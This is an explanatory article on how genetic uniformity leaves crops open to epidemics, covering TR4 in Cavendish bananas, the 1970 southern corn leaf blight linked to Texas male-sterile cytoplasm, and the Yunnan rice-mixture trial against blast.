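TR4 has spread through south and western Asia and reached Africa in 2013, when it appeared in Mozambique. The first confirmed cases in Latin America were in Colombia in 2019, followed by Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023, according to FreshPlaza's *Switching to Fairtrade bananas helps growers prevent the spread of TR4*. Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, detected it in September 2025.

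By July 2026, Ecuador's plant health agency, Agrocalidad, had confirmed a second outbreak in the coastal province of El Oro. It found the outbreak with drones, on land next to the first. Ecuador still had two confirmed outbreaks in September, both under monitoring, according to Agualongo Cruz's *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%* (2026). The disease has spread much further in Peru. Piura's regional agriculture office says the disease has affected more than 1,000 hectares in the Chira valley, according to La República's *Exportaciones de banano peruano crecen 24,6%, pero Fusarium afecta más de 1.000* (2026).

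Costa Rica's agriculture ministry said in November 2026 that TR4 was not present in the country. It had just finished a two-week drill in which staff practised responding to a suspicious plant, from laboratory tests to containment, according to Infobae's *Costa Rica pone a prueba su respuesta ante un hongo que amenaza* (2026). Panama held a similar exercise in July in case the fungus arrived, according to Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026).

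TR4 has not yet reduced Ecuador's exports. The country shipped 348.8 million boxes of bananas between January and October 2026, 11 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to El Comercio's *Ecuador exportó 348,8 millones de cajas de banano hasta octubre de 2026*. Moving water can carry the fungus, and the same article reports that a flood covered at least 1,000 hectares of bananas and other crops near an infected plot. Teleamazonas cites an Ecuadorian university's projection that a severe spread could cost the country up to 8.3 billion dollars over 30 years. That averages about 280 million a year, or roughly 8 percent of what Ecuador now earns from bananas, which would be a serious loss but much less than the collapse of the industry.

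### Resistant replacements

In the 1950s the banana trade had a resistant variety ready to plant, but no equally good substitute for Cavendish is on the market now. Taiwan has still kept growing bananas, although the fungus has infected more than 80 percent of its farms. The Taiwan Banana Research Institute took shoots from plants that seemed less affected, raised thousands of plantlets from them in the laboratory, and planted the most promising in contaminated soil. Some had mutated and survived better. Farmers began growing the first of these variants commercially in 1992, and seven are now available. According to Lee, the best are 80 to 90 percent resistant. Searching through enough copies of a clone can therefore turn up partially resistant mutants.

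Other candidates come from conventional breeding. Hybrids from FHIA, a Honduran research foundation, resisted TR4 in field trials in China. China's newer Zhongre No. 1 is resistant, but it can still become infected and pass on the fungus. Resistance in one country does not guarantee resistance in another. Australian researchers irradiated a Cavendish clone and obtained a selection that withstood race 4 in Queensland, but Ploetz reports that it succumbed in Taiwan. Costa Rica's national university is now using gamma radiation to look for useful mutations.

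Chiquita, the successor to United Fruit, and the biotechnology company KeyGene have announced a fertile form of Cavendish called Yellowdish. Crosses between Yellowdish and resistant bananas have produced viable offspring, and the developers hope to have a commercial variety by 2030. They still have to combine resistance with the yield, taste and appearance of Cavendish.

Genetic engineering can make Cavendish resistant while changing little else about it. Australian scientists have tried a resistance gene from a wild banana and a nematode gene that blocks cell death, and ProMusa reports that two of their lines stayed free of disease through a three-year field trial. QCAV-4, an Australian banana with a gene from a wild relative, is approved as food in Australia and New Zealand, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Учёные нашли способ спасти бананы от опасной болезни*, which cites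 the Guardian. That approval does not cover importers elsewhere, such as the European Union, which bought 58 percent of Peru's banana exports by value in the first eight months of 2026. If the whole trade adopted QCAV-4, it would again depend on one clone, whose protection against TR4 would rely on one added gene.

### Would a mixed crop have helped?

In the 1920s, a company selling both Gros Michel and Cavendish would have needed two systems for packing, shipping and ripening, because Gros Michel travelled as loose bunches and Cavendish needed boxes. If the company had mixed them in the same field, workers would also have had to sort them at harvest. Planting them on separate farms would have avoided the sorting and given United Fruit some experience with boxes decades before it needed them. Nobody seems to have calculated what this would have cost. Ploetz's figure of 400 million dollars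 gives a rough idea of the plantation losses at stake, but even an early start with Cavendish would have prevented only some of them.

The closest evidence on whether mixing would have slowed the disease comes from smallholders. In Jamaica, many of them grew Gros Michel in scattered plots among other crops, and the epidemic moved more slowly there than on the large plantations of Central America. Small farms in Costa Rica also kept producing bananas in districts that United Fruit had largely abandoned. But Jamaican growers enforced stricter quarantines, and small farms probably exchanged fewer workers, tools and suckers, so the other crops may not fully explain the slower spread. The delay did not save the export crop. In 1933, Jamaica's governor was already speaking of the "final destruction" of Gros Michel (Ploetz, 2015). Smallholders in some places still grow it in gardens and mixed plots.

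An Indonesian quoted by FreshPlaza says that farmers there now plant coffee and cocoa among their bananas to stop TR4 from spreading, but the article gives no figures for disease with and without the other crops. The idea is plausible because plants that the fungus cannot infect would separate the banana roots. They would do much less against fungus that arrives in floodwater, on a machete or inside a sucker. The spores also last for decades, so a susceptible plant that escapes infection one year remains at risk for as long as it stands in infested ground.

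A field planted half with Gros Michel and half with Cavendish would have kept its Cavendish plants when race 1 killed the rest. This is a form of insurance that works even if mixing cultivars does not slow the disease. A field of only Cavendish would have done better against race 1, but the best argument for keeping several cultivars is that nobody knows which strain will come next. Growing these two together would not have protected a plantation from TR4, which kills both.

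Farmers who grow bananas for local markets already plant many kinds, with mixed results against Panama disease. Race 1 has eliminated Silk, a prized dessert banana, from many areas, and it also attacks Pome and Pisang Awak. Race 2 has damaged the cooking banana Bluggoe. Africa suffered less from race 1 because its plantains and East African highland bananas largely resist it. Ploetz warned in 2005 that TR4 can infect cultivars, including plantains, that supply more than 80 percent of the world's bananas. But preliminary results from a field trial in the Philippines in 2011 and 2012 suggested that plantains and East African highland bananas might resist TR4 as well.

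## The southern corn leaf blight of 1970

The American corn crop of 1970 was much more varied than the export banana. Seed companies sold many hybrids, bred from many inbred lines. But most of these hybrids carried Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T, an inherited trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. That year a new race of a familiar fungus attacked plants with this trait, and the United States lost about 15 percent of its corn. Seed companies then stopped using the trait, and by 1972 the epidemic was over.

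### How most hybrids came to share one trait

A corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down. To produce hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines near each other and lets only one shed pollen, so every kernel on the other is a cross between the two. For decades, companies did this by detasseling: workers went through the fields and pulled the tassels off the plants that would bear the seed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), hybrids came into use in the 1920s and had taken over the Corn Belt, the main corn region of the Midwest, by the end of the 1930s. Detasseling was therefore a large seasonal job, and companies wanted to avoid it.

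Schnable Lab's *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility* defines the trait, which replaced detasseling, as a maternally inherited inability to produce working pollen. The cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains mitochondria, which have their own small genome. A seed gets its mitochondria from the egg rather than the pollen, so if the seed-bearing parent has cms-T, all its offspring do too. A farmer's crop needs pollen to set grain, so breeders could choose a pollen parent with two "restorer" genes in its nucleus. The resulting plants made pollen but still had the Texas cytoplasm.

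Breeders could put cms-T into an existing inbred line by using that line as the father in several generations of crosses. The descendants had nearly all the nuclear genes of the original line and the cytoplasm of the first mother, so companies could convert their best lines one by one and go on selling much the same hybrids. According to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, breeders knew of several kinds of cytoplasmic male sterility but preferred the Texas kind because it did not break down in hot weather.

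Companies had used male-sterile cytoplasm widely since the early 1960s. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in 1970 contained cms-T. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the share at more than 85 percent. Terry Williams, who joined the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred as a researcher that summer, remembered it as about 80 percent. Truthdig's *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People* says up to 90 percent but wrongly describes cms-T as a single variety of corn. The case was unusual because farmers were growing many varieties that shared one small component.

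The crop was also fairly uniform in its nuclear genes. In 1969, hybrids made from six inbred lines covered at least 71 percent of the corn land, according to National Research Council figures. But more inbred lines would have given no protection against the new race if companies had converted those lines to cms-T as well.

### One protein with two effects

Corn with cms-T has a mitochondrial gene, T-urf13, that other corn lacks. According to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, the gene arose when parts of two ordinary mitochondrial genes joined. About 88 percent of its sequence comes from a stretch of DNA that does not normally code for protein. The gene produces a small protein, URF13, which sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion.

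The fungus *Cochliobolus heterostrophus*, which pathologists in 1970 knew as *Helminthosporium maydis*, causes southern corn leaf blight. Its older form, race O, was a minor problem in the United States. The new form, race T, makes a chemical called T-toxin. In *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) identify toxin production as the essential difference between the races.

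Mitochondria use an electrical charge across their inner membrane to produce energy for the cell. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* explains that when certain toxins bind to URF13, the protein forms pores in this membrane. The charge then leaks away and the cell dies. Corn with normal cytoplasm has no URF13, so T-toxin cannot open pores in its mitochondria this way. T-urf13 endangers the plant by giving the pathogen's toxin something to bind to, unlike a typical resistance gene, which helps the plant detect a pathogen.

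URF13 also prevents the plant from making pollen, even without the fungus's toxin. *The Genetics, Pathology, and Molecular Biology of T-Cytoplasm Male Sterility in Maize* (Wise, Bronson and colleagues, 1999) describes how the tapetum, the layer of cells that feeds developing pollen, breaks down too early in cms-T plants. Tapetum cells are rich in mitochondria, which may explain why they are damaged while the rest of the plant grows normally. How URF13 damages them is less well understood than how it reacts to the toxin.

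The best evidence that one gene causes both effects comes from laboratory mutants. Researchers grew plants from cultured cms-T tissue, and some of them both made pollen and withstood the toxin. The plants passed on these changes through the mother, which suggested that the cause was in the cytoplasm. *Mutation to male fertility and toxin insensitivity in Texas (T)-cytoplasm maize* (Wise, Pring and Gengenbach, 1987) linked the changes to an error in a mitochondrial gene, and *A five-base-pair insertion is associated with mutation to male fertility* describes the error as five extra letters of DNA. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so this insertion changes how they read the rest of the gene.

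By choosing reliably sterile corn, breeders also chose corn with a target for T-toxin. Exposing the plants to race O would not have revealed this, because race O does not make the toxin. Plants with cms-T are also sensitive to methomyl, an insecticide, but the weakness would not have shown in their yield or appearance in a healthy field.

Bruns describes race T as a natural mutation, but it was a much larger change than the mutations that usually overcome a resistance gene. Haridas and colleagues sequenced four strains of race T and two of race O, and found that race T has roughly a million letters of DNA that race O lacks, including ten genes for making the toxin. These genes are arranged the same way in all four race T strains, which suggests that the race arose only once. It is still unknown when it arose or where the extra DNA came from.

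### Warnings before 1970

Bruns writes that the new form of the fungus was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, at about the time American companies were adopting cms-T on a large scale. In an interview in the radio report *Crop seeds, part 1* (Heistad, 1984), Donald Duvick, Pioneer's chief corn breeder, said that breeders had not known the trait made corn susceptible to the blight. Bauer likewise writes that nobody knew of the weakness when breeders first put cms-T into hybrids.

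A clearer American warning came from a different disease. In the autumn of 1967, Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, examined corn with unfamiliar symptoms on a seed producer's land. He and his colleagues called the disease yellow leaf blight, and it flourished in the cool, wet weather of the next spring. In the seed fields, the female plants with cms-T were badly blighted, but the male plants beside them were hardly affected.

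Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that one version had cms-T and the other did not. Those with cms-T were susceptible and those without it were resistant. Because only the cytoplasm differed, nuclear genes could not explain the result.

Worf presented these findings to a meeting of seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested that they go back to normal cytoplasm for seed meant for vulnerable sites. According to his account, a personal recollection written in 2020, the trade's chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and attacked the idea. The seed that farmers planted in 1970 was grown in the summer of 1969, so if producers had taken his advice, some of the 1970 crop would have been resistant. But Worf was warning them about yellow leaf blight, and only in places where it was likely to be bad.

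In 1969 growers in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa found scattered fields where southern corn leaf blight was unusually severe on cms-T plants. Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, noticed the symptoms that autumn, when the next year's seed was already in storage. In April 1970 he and his colleagues Dave Smith and Sung Lim ran experiments that traced the problem to the cytoplasm. That spring, when there was little other seed to plant, Hooker wrote that American hybrids had varied parents but "essentially uniform" cytoplasm, which left most of the crop exposed to a possible epidemic.

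### The epidemic of 1970

The disease appeared in February near Belle Glade, in southern Florida, according to Webgrower's *Corn Panic*. By June it had spread through Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and other south-eastern states. Moist winds carried huge numbers of spores north to Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and then to Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. In July it reached Minnesota, where it affected about 15 percent of the corn area, according to Farm Progress (2020). By late August it was in Michigan and Ontario. Drought limited its damage in the western Corn Belt.

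Infection usually began as small tan spots on the lower leaves and spread up the plant. In favourable weather the spots could multiply and kill a susceptible plant within 10 to 14 days. Race T also attacked the stalks and ears. Infected kernels rotted, and weakened stalks fell over before harvest. Phil Specht, who was farming in Iowa, told Heistad that he and a neighbour drove around their township one Sunday in August and found blight in every field where they stopped.

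Some fields escaped the blight. Pioneer had not yet converted its new hybrid, 3369A, to cms-T, and Williams gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres of it near Vincennes, Indiana. Williams recalled that the field stood out so much that other farmers drove there to find out what his father had done differently. Poorly drained fields of susceptible corn often yielded only 10 to 15 bushels an acre that year, compared with a national average of about 72. One field of a new hybrid is only an anecdote, but it fits Worf and Arny's experiment.

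### How much corn was lost

Estimates of the national loss range from 10 percent, in TIME's *The Farm Plague* (early 1971), to 25 percent, from Shike. Heistad reported 20 percent, or about a billion bushels. Most specialists put the loss at 15 or 16 percent.

Bauer compares the harvest with the government's July 1970 forecast. The crop fell about 700 million bushels, or 15 percent, short of the 4.8 billion forecast. The average yield was 71.7 bushels an acre instead of the expected 83.1, a shortfall of just under 14 percent, although Bauer gives it as 15 percent. These figures include losses from drought, so they overstate the damage from blight unless the July forecast was too low.

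In a conference talk, the plant pathologist Jerald Pataky (2020) instead compared 1970 with 1969. He said that the average yield fell by 16 percent and that race T was largely responsible. This comparison also includes the effects of weather. The loss was about a billion dollars at the time, which Bruns converts to at least 6 billion in 2015 prices.

The damage varied widely by region, which national averages don't show. Some Gulf coast states lost more than half of their corn, according to The Sun's *Tarnished Gold*, while parts of the western Corn Belt had more trouble with drought than with blight.

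### The recovery in 1971 and 1972

The remedy was to stop using cms-T and go back to detasseling. Seed companies could do this because they still had resistant, normal-cytoplasm versions of the lines they needed. A male-sterile line cannot pollinate itself, so companies had to keep a fertile version of the same line to supply the pollen whenever they wanted to multiply it. However, they did not have enough resistant seed to plant the whole country.

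Companies went into 1971 with enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop, according to Shike. They grew more seed over the winter and released new hybrids without the usual years of testing. Some farmers had to plant seed saved from hybrid plants, which does not breed true, or ordinary grain from their storage bins. TIME reported that salesmen were bootlegging resistant seed at high prices. The magazine also warned that the blight could destroy up to half of the 1971 crop if the weather favoured it.

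That summer the Corn Blight Watch Experiment tracked the disease across the Corn Belt. Bauer, who worked at a Purdue University laboratory that studied land from aircraft and satellites, describes how observers visited sample fields along flight lines every two weeks and graded the blight on a six-level scale. In late August, when the crop was nearly mature, about 55 percent of the area had slight or mild infection. Less than 20 percent of the area had moderate or severe infection, including about 5 percent where it was severe. The 1971 crop had the highest average yield recorded up to then.

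Bauer considers the weather the main reason for this result. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt, so it was present earlier than in 1970, and a large share of the crop was still susceptible. But a warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks earlier than usual, which meant much of the corn was nearly mature before the disease could do serious harm. From mid-July to mid-August the weather was cool and dry, which slowed the fungus and suited the corn.

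Seed also helped, because farmers outside the deep South planted 5 to 20 percent more normal-cytoplasm corn than experts had expected. More of the resistant seed went to Illinois, Indiana, eastern Iowa and Missouri, where the blight had been worst in 1970, and more of the susceptible seed went to areas that had escaped it. Blight was again most severe where it had been bad the year before, but few cms-T plants were growing there. Putting the scarce resistant seed where the risk was greatest probably prevented more damage than spreading it evenly would have. Because the weather was so favourable, however, it is unclear from the 1971 harvest how well this arrangement would have worked in a year like 1970.

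Companies detasselled their seed fields again in the summer of 1971, and the seed from those fields supplied the 1972 crop. Race T was no longer a serious problem that year. According to Pataky, the average yield was 10 percent higher than ever before.

### The Georgia blends

The shortage of resistant seed raised the question of whether mixing it with susceptible seed would help. In 1971 Sumner and Littrell, two plant pathologists in Georgia, planted plots with different proportions of cms-T and normal corn and inoculated some of the cms-T plants with race T. *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology* (1974) reports that yield loss was directly proportional to the percentage of cms-T plants and also depended on the plants' distance from the inoculated ones.

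Suppose a plot of pure cms-T corn lost 40 percent of its yield. With losses proportional to the number of cms-T plants, a plot with half as many would lose 20 percent, and the average loss per cms-T plant would be the same in both. If the resistant plants had protected their neighbours by slowing the spread of the fungus, the half-and-half plot would have lost less than 20 percent. The blends therefore reduced losses by having fewer susceptible plants, with no sign that those plants were safer than in a pure stand.

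This was a small experiment with one disease at one site in the deep South, where conditions suit the fungus. Planting blends over a large area might have given a different result, because fewer spores would have blown in from outside. But the experiment directly tested mixing resistant and susceptible corn during the epidemic, and it gave no evidence of extra protection.

The experiment also showed that blends would not have got rid of the fungus. Race T survived the winter in crop debris from all the mixtures, although it was more abundant in debris from cms-T plants. Where the debris was ploughed under, cms-T plants had fewer spots until the end of May 1971, and corn planted in mid-March had fewer spots than corn planted in mid-April.

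### Was the epidemic a mistake or bad luck?

The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) made the epidemic a lasting example of the danger of genetic uniformity. It warned that other major crops could suffer similar outbreaks and recommended that breeders diversify those crops' genetics. In 2017, Bruns called the epidemic a warning to the seed business never again to narrow a crop's genetics so far.

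Many breeders were less worried. In a survey Duvick published in 1984, only 5 percent of corn breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, while 64 percent said it was not serious. Among wheat breeders, 25 percent called it serious. Breeders know their crops well, but they have an interest in defending their work, and few of them would have worried about cytoplasm in the mid-1960s, so their confidence is not strong evidence either way.

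Some people doubt that 1970 was much of a disaster. *Blight is right*, a post on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, responds to a commenter who had once shown an audience about 70 years of changes in American corn yields with the dates removed. He asked them to pick out the blight year, and nobody could. The post agrees that 1970 does not look extraordinary. The dip that year is easier to see on a graph that removes the long rise in yields, but 1988, a drought year, and 1993, a flood year, still look worse.

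The author replies that the weather in 1970 was fine, so the fall in yield must have had another cause. That is too strong, because Bauer reports severe drought in some areas. Darrel Good, a University of Illinois economist whom the author consulted, was fairly sure that blight had caused the fall but said its effect was hard to separate from the weather's.

The yield series shows that American farming could absorb the loss and that bad weather can reduce the harvest as much as the blight did, but it does not show that the danger was small. The loss lasted only one year because companies replaced the seed and the weather in 1971 was favourable. With another warm, wet summer and half the crop still susceptible, there might well have been a second bad year. National yields are also a poor guide to how much a farmer in Mississippi lost.

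Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, accept that the epidemic was serious, with a loss of about 16 percent, worth about 8 billion dollars in current terms. They see it as an unusual and unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, and reject the usual view that breeders and seed companies made a catastrophic mistake. They also present the quick recovery as a success for publicly funded research. In an earlier comment to Shike, Pataky put more weight on uniformity, saying the blight taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable."

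A good deal of evidence supports the case for bad luck. The trait had worked well for years, its side effect was invisible without the right toxin, and race T probably acquired the ability to make that toxin only once. But Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, point out that a second fungus with the same preference for cms-T corn appeared at about the same time. It caused the yellow leaf blight that Worf had studied, and it makes its own toxin. Two such fungi within a few years could be a coincidence, but more likely the huge area of cms-T corn allowed previously rare fungi to become common. Condon and colleagues also found the genes for T-toxin in other species and concluded that the genes are probably ancient, so the ability to make the toxin may be much older than cms-T.

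Nobody could have predicted race T in 1960, but luck does not account for the scale of the loss, because companies chose to use the same cytoplasm in more than four-fifths of the crop. If only half of the crop had carried cms-T, and national losses had been proportional to that share, as they were in the Georgia plots, the loss would have been 8 or 9 percent instead of 15. This estimate is rough because it ignores drought and assumes that small plots are a guide to a whole country. The reduction might have been larger if the epidemic had also spread more slowly between fields.

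To limit cms-T to half of the crop, companies would have had to detassel more of their seed fields or use kinds of male sterility that were less reliable in hot weather. They would also have needed a reason to vary the cytoplasm. A company that wanted to spread its risk in 1965 would naturally have used more inbred lines, which would have made the crop more diverse but no safer from race T. The results from Wisconsin in 1968 gave the industry a specific reason to diversify the cytoplasm, and the argument that it made a mistake is most convincing from that point.

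Stephen Smith, a plant scientist at Pioneer, argued in Heistad's report that uniform fields are less dangerous when breeders have varied stocks in reserve, which let them respond to a new disease with new varieties. The recovery from the blight supports his argument, since the normal cytoplasm that replaced cms-T came from such stocks. But a reserve takes time to use. Hooker's group identified the problem in April 1970, but companies needed a full season to grow enough new seed, so most farmers could not plant resistant corn until 1972.

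## The Yunnan rice trial of 1998 and 1999

In the Georgia corn blends, a susceptible plant was no safer among resistant neighbours than among plants like itself. A much larger rice trial in Yunnan, in south-west China, had the opposite result. In 1998 and 1999, farmers planted single rows of a rice that easily catches blast among rows of hybrids that mostly resist it, and the disease nearly disappeared from the susceptible rows. Zhu Youyong, a plant pathologist at Yunnan Agricultural University, and his colleagues reported this in "Genetic diversity and disease control in rice", published in *Nature* in August 2000. A doctoral thesis, *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China* (2009), describes the work as one of the most successful and widely publicised uses of crop diversity against disease.

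### Blast and sticky rice

The blast fungus, *Magnaporthe oryzae* (*M. grisea* in older papers), makes spots on the leaves and can kill seedlings, but it does more harm when it attacks the stem just below the panicle, the branched head that carries the grain. The grains above the infection then fill poorly or not at all. Yunnan's cool, wet climate suits the fungus. The research team's longer account of the trial, in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001), attributes more than half of the local losses from rice disease between 1971 and 1992 to blast.

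By the 1990s blast was no longer a serious problem on the hybrid indica rice that most farmers in the area grew, because breeders had given it resistance genes. Glutinous (sticky) rice still lost about 32 percent of its harvest to the disease, and farmers who grew susceptible varieties sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season. Farmers still grew some glutinous rice because people eat it at festivals and family occasions, and because it sold for about twice the price of hybrid rice. Its tall, weak stems also tend to fall over in wind and rain, which farmers call lodging.

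The planting pattern came partly from the farmers. In 1997 Chris Mundt, an American plant pathologist visiting the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, suggested mixing the seed of different varieties, but farmers disliked the idea. The team then planted different varieties in neighbouring fields of about a fifteenth of a hectare each, but blast was still severe in the susceptible rice. In another village, farmers changed the researchers' plan and planted one row of glutinous rice for every four rows of hybrid, and there was much less disease. Some people there had been doing something similar, in no fixed pattern, since about 1983.

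The two attempts suggest that the varieties had to be close together for the mixture to work. This is weak evidence, because the attempts took place in different villages and were not set up as a comparison.

### The fields and the control plots

In 1998 the mixtures covered all the rice fields in five townships of Shiping County, an area of 812 hectares. In 1999 the trial grew to 3,342 hectares in ten townships, five in Shiping and five in neighbouring Jianshui. Farmers managed the fields as usual. Each mixture paired one of two glutinous varieties, Huangkenuo or Zinuo, with one of two hybrids, Shanyou 22 or Shanyou 63. In the second year some farmers planted six rows of hybrid rice, instead of four, for each row of glutinous rice.

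A mixed field had the same density of hybrid plants as a field of hybrid alone, plus the added row of glutinous rice, so it had more rice plants in total.

To measure the effect, the team chose three survey sites in each township, for a total of 15 in 1998 and 30 in 1999. At each site they divided one field into three plots of 100 to 450 square metres. One plot had the mixture most common among local farmers, another had only the glutinous variety from that mixture, and the third had only the hybrid. The researchers scored blast by the percentage of panicle branches that the disease had killed.

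Even at their maximum size, the single-variety plots would have covered less than 1.4 of the 812 hectares in 1998 and less than 2.7 of the 3,342 in 1999. The team kept them small on purpose. Mundt (2002), in *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management*, explains that a plot of pure susceptible rice produces huge numbers of spores, which in an ordinary field experiment drift into neighboring mixed plots and can hide the benefit of mixing.

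### What the two headline figures measure

The *Nature* paper is famous for reporting that glutinous rice had 94 percent less severe blast and 89 percent greater yield in the mixture than when grown alone. Both figures apply only to the glutinous varieties, which took up about a fifth of the rows.

| | Result in the mixture | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Blast on glutinous rice | 94% less severe | glutinous rice alone |
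| Yield of glutinous rice, for the area it occupied | 89% higher | glutinous rice alone |
| Blast on hybrids, 1998 | 1–25% less severe | hybrid alone |
| Blast on hybrids, 1999 | 59% less severe on average | hybrid alone |
| Total grain per hectare | 0.83–0.92 tonnes more | hybrid alone |

According to PANNA, a North American group that campaigns against pesticides, blast severity on the glutinous rice in 1998 was 20 percent in pure stands and 1 percent in mixtures. The hybrids had little blast to begin with, so the 59 percent reduction in 1999 made little difference to their harvest.

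The gain for the whole field was much smaller than 89 percent. An IRRI announcement on the seed-trade site SeedQuest gives the 1998 harvest as 9 tonnes of hybrid rice and nearly 1 tonne of glutinous rice per hectare. The mixture produced roughly a tenth more grain than hybrid rice alone, and nearly all of the extra was glutinous rice from the added rows. News reports often left out this distinction. FWi's *Mixed strains can boost yields*, a summary for British farmers of a story in The Times, reported that yields were 89 percent higher than in fields with only one variety.

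The trial also let farmers use less fungicide. The team reported that most of the mixed area had a single spray against panicle blast in 1998 and that it needed no leaf or panicle sprays in 1999, but added that this may not be possible in every season. A survey of 104 farmers who had adopted the mixtures in the same two counties found that they still sprayed pesticide about once in 1999, though some of this may have been for insects. Farmers who had not adopted the mixtures sprayed three times.

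### How much of the extra yield came from less blast

Better disease control probably explains only part of the 89 percent gain in yield. If blast destroys 32 percent of a crop, eliminating it raises the yield from 68 to 100, a gain of 47 percent. For disease control alone to produce an 89 percent gain, the glutinous rice would have to have been losing 47 percent of its grain to blast. The control plots were not sprayed against leaf blast, so they may have lost more than the usual third, but a loss of almost half is hard to reconcile with an average of 20 percent dead panicle branches.

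Lodging accounts for some of the difference. The 2009 thesis found that preventing it was an important additional benefit of the mixtures, because the shorter hybrids kept the tall glutinous plants upright. Tall plants in a single row also get more light than they would among other tall plants. But the thesis found only a marginal gain in land productivity from differences in how the two kinds of rice used resources. The glutinous rows may therefore have gained some of their extra light by taking it from the hybrids.

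A later trial in Sichuan, the province to the north, supports this explanation. Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, reports that farmers there tested the mixtures on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001. A long drought kept blast low even in susceptible rice grown alone. The mixed fields still produced 0.5 to 1 tonne more per hectare than hybrid rice. After a rainstorm, glutinous rice grown alone fell over, while glutinous rice in the mixtures stayed up. The gain in total grain was about as large as in Yunnan, although there was very little disease to control.

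### Why blast was so much lower

Zhu and his colleagues proposed several causes for the fall in disease. The most straightforward is the greater distance between susceptible plants. When spores from a diseased glutinous plant land on rice in a pure stand, most land on plants they can infect, whereas in the mixture most land on hybrids and fail. The reduction compounds with each cycle of infection. Mundt concludes in his review that this dilution of spores often seems to be the main reason mixtures work in cereals. He also reports that rice mixtures control blast somewhat better when the varieties are mixed within rows than when they are in separate rows, as expected if distance matters. The Yunnan trial compared only one basic arrangement with pure stands, so it could not measure how much distance contributed.

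The second proposed cause is a drier canopy. Blast needs moisture to infect a plant, and the glutinous varieties were 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrid. In a pure stand their panicles crowd together and stay damp, but in a mixture they rise above the hybrids into sun and moving air. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (2005) measured humidity at the height of the glutinous panicles at eight in the morning and found the mixtures drier. This is good evidence that the canopy changed, but mixing also spaced out the susceptible plants, so it is unclear how much of the fall in disease came from dryness.

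If dryness was a large part of the effect, the result depended on the varieties differing in height as well as resistance, because two varieties of equal height would not dry the canopy in this way. Dryness also cannot easily explain the smaller reduction in blast on the hybrids, because taller plants stood over them.

Induced resistance might explain some of that reduction. A spore that lands on a plant it cannot infect can still set off the plant's defences, which give some protection against other spores that could have infected it. Mundt cites a field study of yellow rust in wheat mixtures in which induced resistance accounted for about 30 percent of the reduction in disease. Japanese researchers whose work appears in the volume by Mew and colleagues reported the same kind of effect with the blast fungus on rice. But none of this work measured the size of the effect in Yunnan, and the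 team was still setting up experiments on it after the trial.

The last suggestion concerns the fungus. A field of one variety favours the few strains that infect it best, while a mixed field supports more strains, none of which dominates. Mundt confirms that mixtures generally have more diverse pathogen populations than pure stands. This diversity does not reduce disease by itself, but it means that more of the spores landing on any one plant are of a kind that cannot infect it, and these may trigger the plant's defences.

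*Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* (2016) proposes a more specific version of this idea, based on work in the Yuanyang terraces, also in Yunnan. Rice has two main subspecies, indica and japonica, and some strains of the fungus specialise in one or the other. Huangkenuo, the glutinous rice, is japonica, and the hybrids are indica. If most strains from each crop did poorly on the other, few infections would have spread between them. The study offers this as a partial explanation and did not test it in the original fields. *Coevolution with Spatially Structured Rice Landraces Maintains Multiple Generalist Lineages*, also based on the Yuanyang terraces, found several lineages of the fungus that infect a broad range of local rice, so specialisation is not universal in the province.

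Several of these causes probably operated together. Zhu, summarizing the work in *Cultivating Biodiversity for Disease Control, a Case Study in China*, wrote that the ecological mechanisms by which diversity suppresses disease "are not fully known". This uncertainty matters most to anyone who wants to copy the method with other varieties. Berkelaar (2004) notes in *Increased Yields, Less Disease* that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast.

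### What the trial did not test

The difference between 20 percent severity and 1 percent is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in both years, in both counties and in all four combinations of varieties. The trial's weaknesses mostly limit what can be concluded about why the result occurred and how far it applies elsewhere.

Each site had whichever of the four combinations local farmers preferred, rather than one assigned at random. The trial is therefore a poor guide to which combination was best, since a pair of varieties might have done well because it grew in places with less blast. This matters less for the main comparison, in which the mixture and the pure stands shared a field.

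The trial also did not separate the effect of mixing varieties from the effect of adding plants. A plot with an extra row of hybrid rice in place of the glutinous row would have shown how much of the extra grain came from planting more rice. A plot with widely spaced glutinous rows and nothing between them would have shown whether the hybrids protected the glutinous plants or whether spacing them out was enough.

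The control plots also had less protection than glutinous rice on an ordinary farm, which farmers normally sprayed several times. The plots were not sprayed for leaf blast, or in 1999 for panicle blast. The 94 percent is a fair measure of the mixture's effect on the disease, but it would overstate the benefit to a farmer who had been controlling blast with fungicide. That farmer would mainly save money and labour on spraying.

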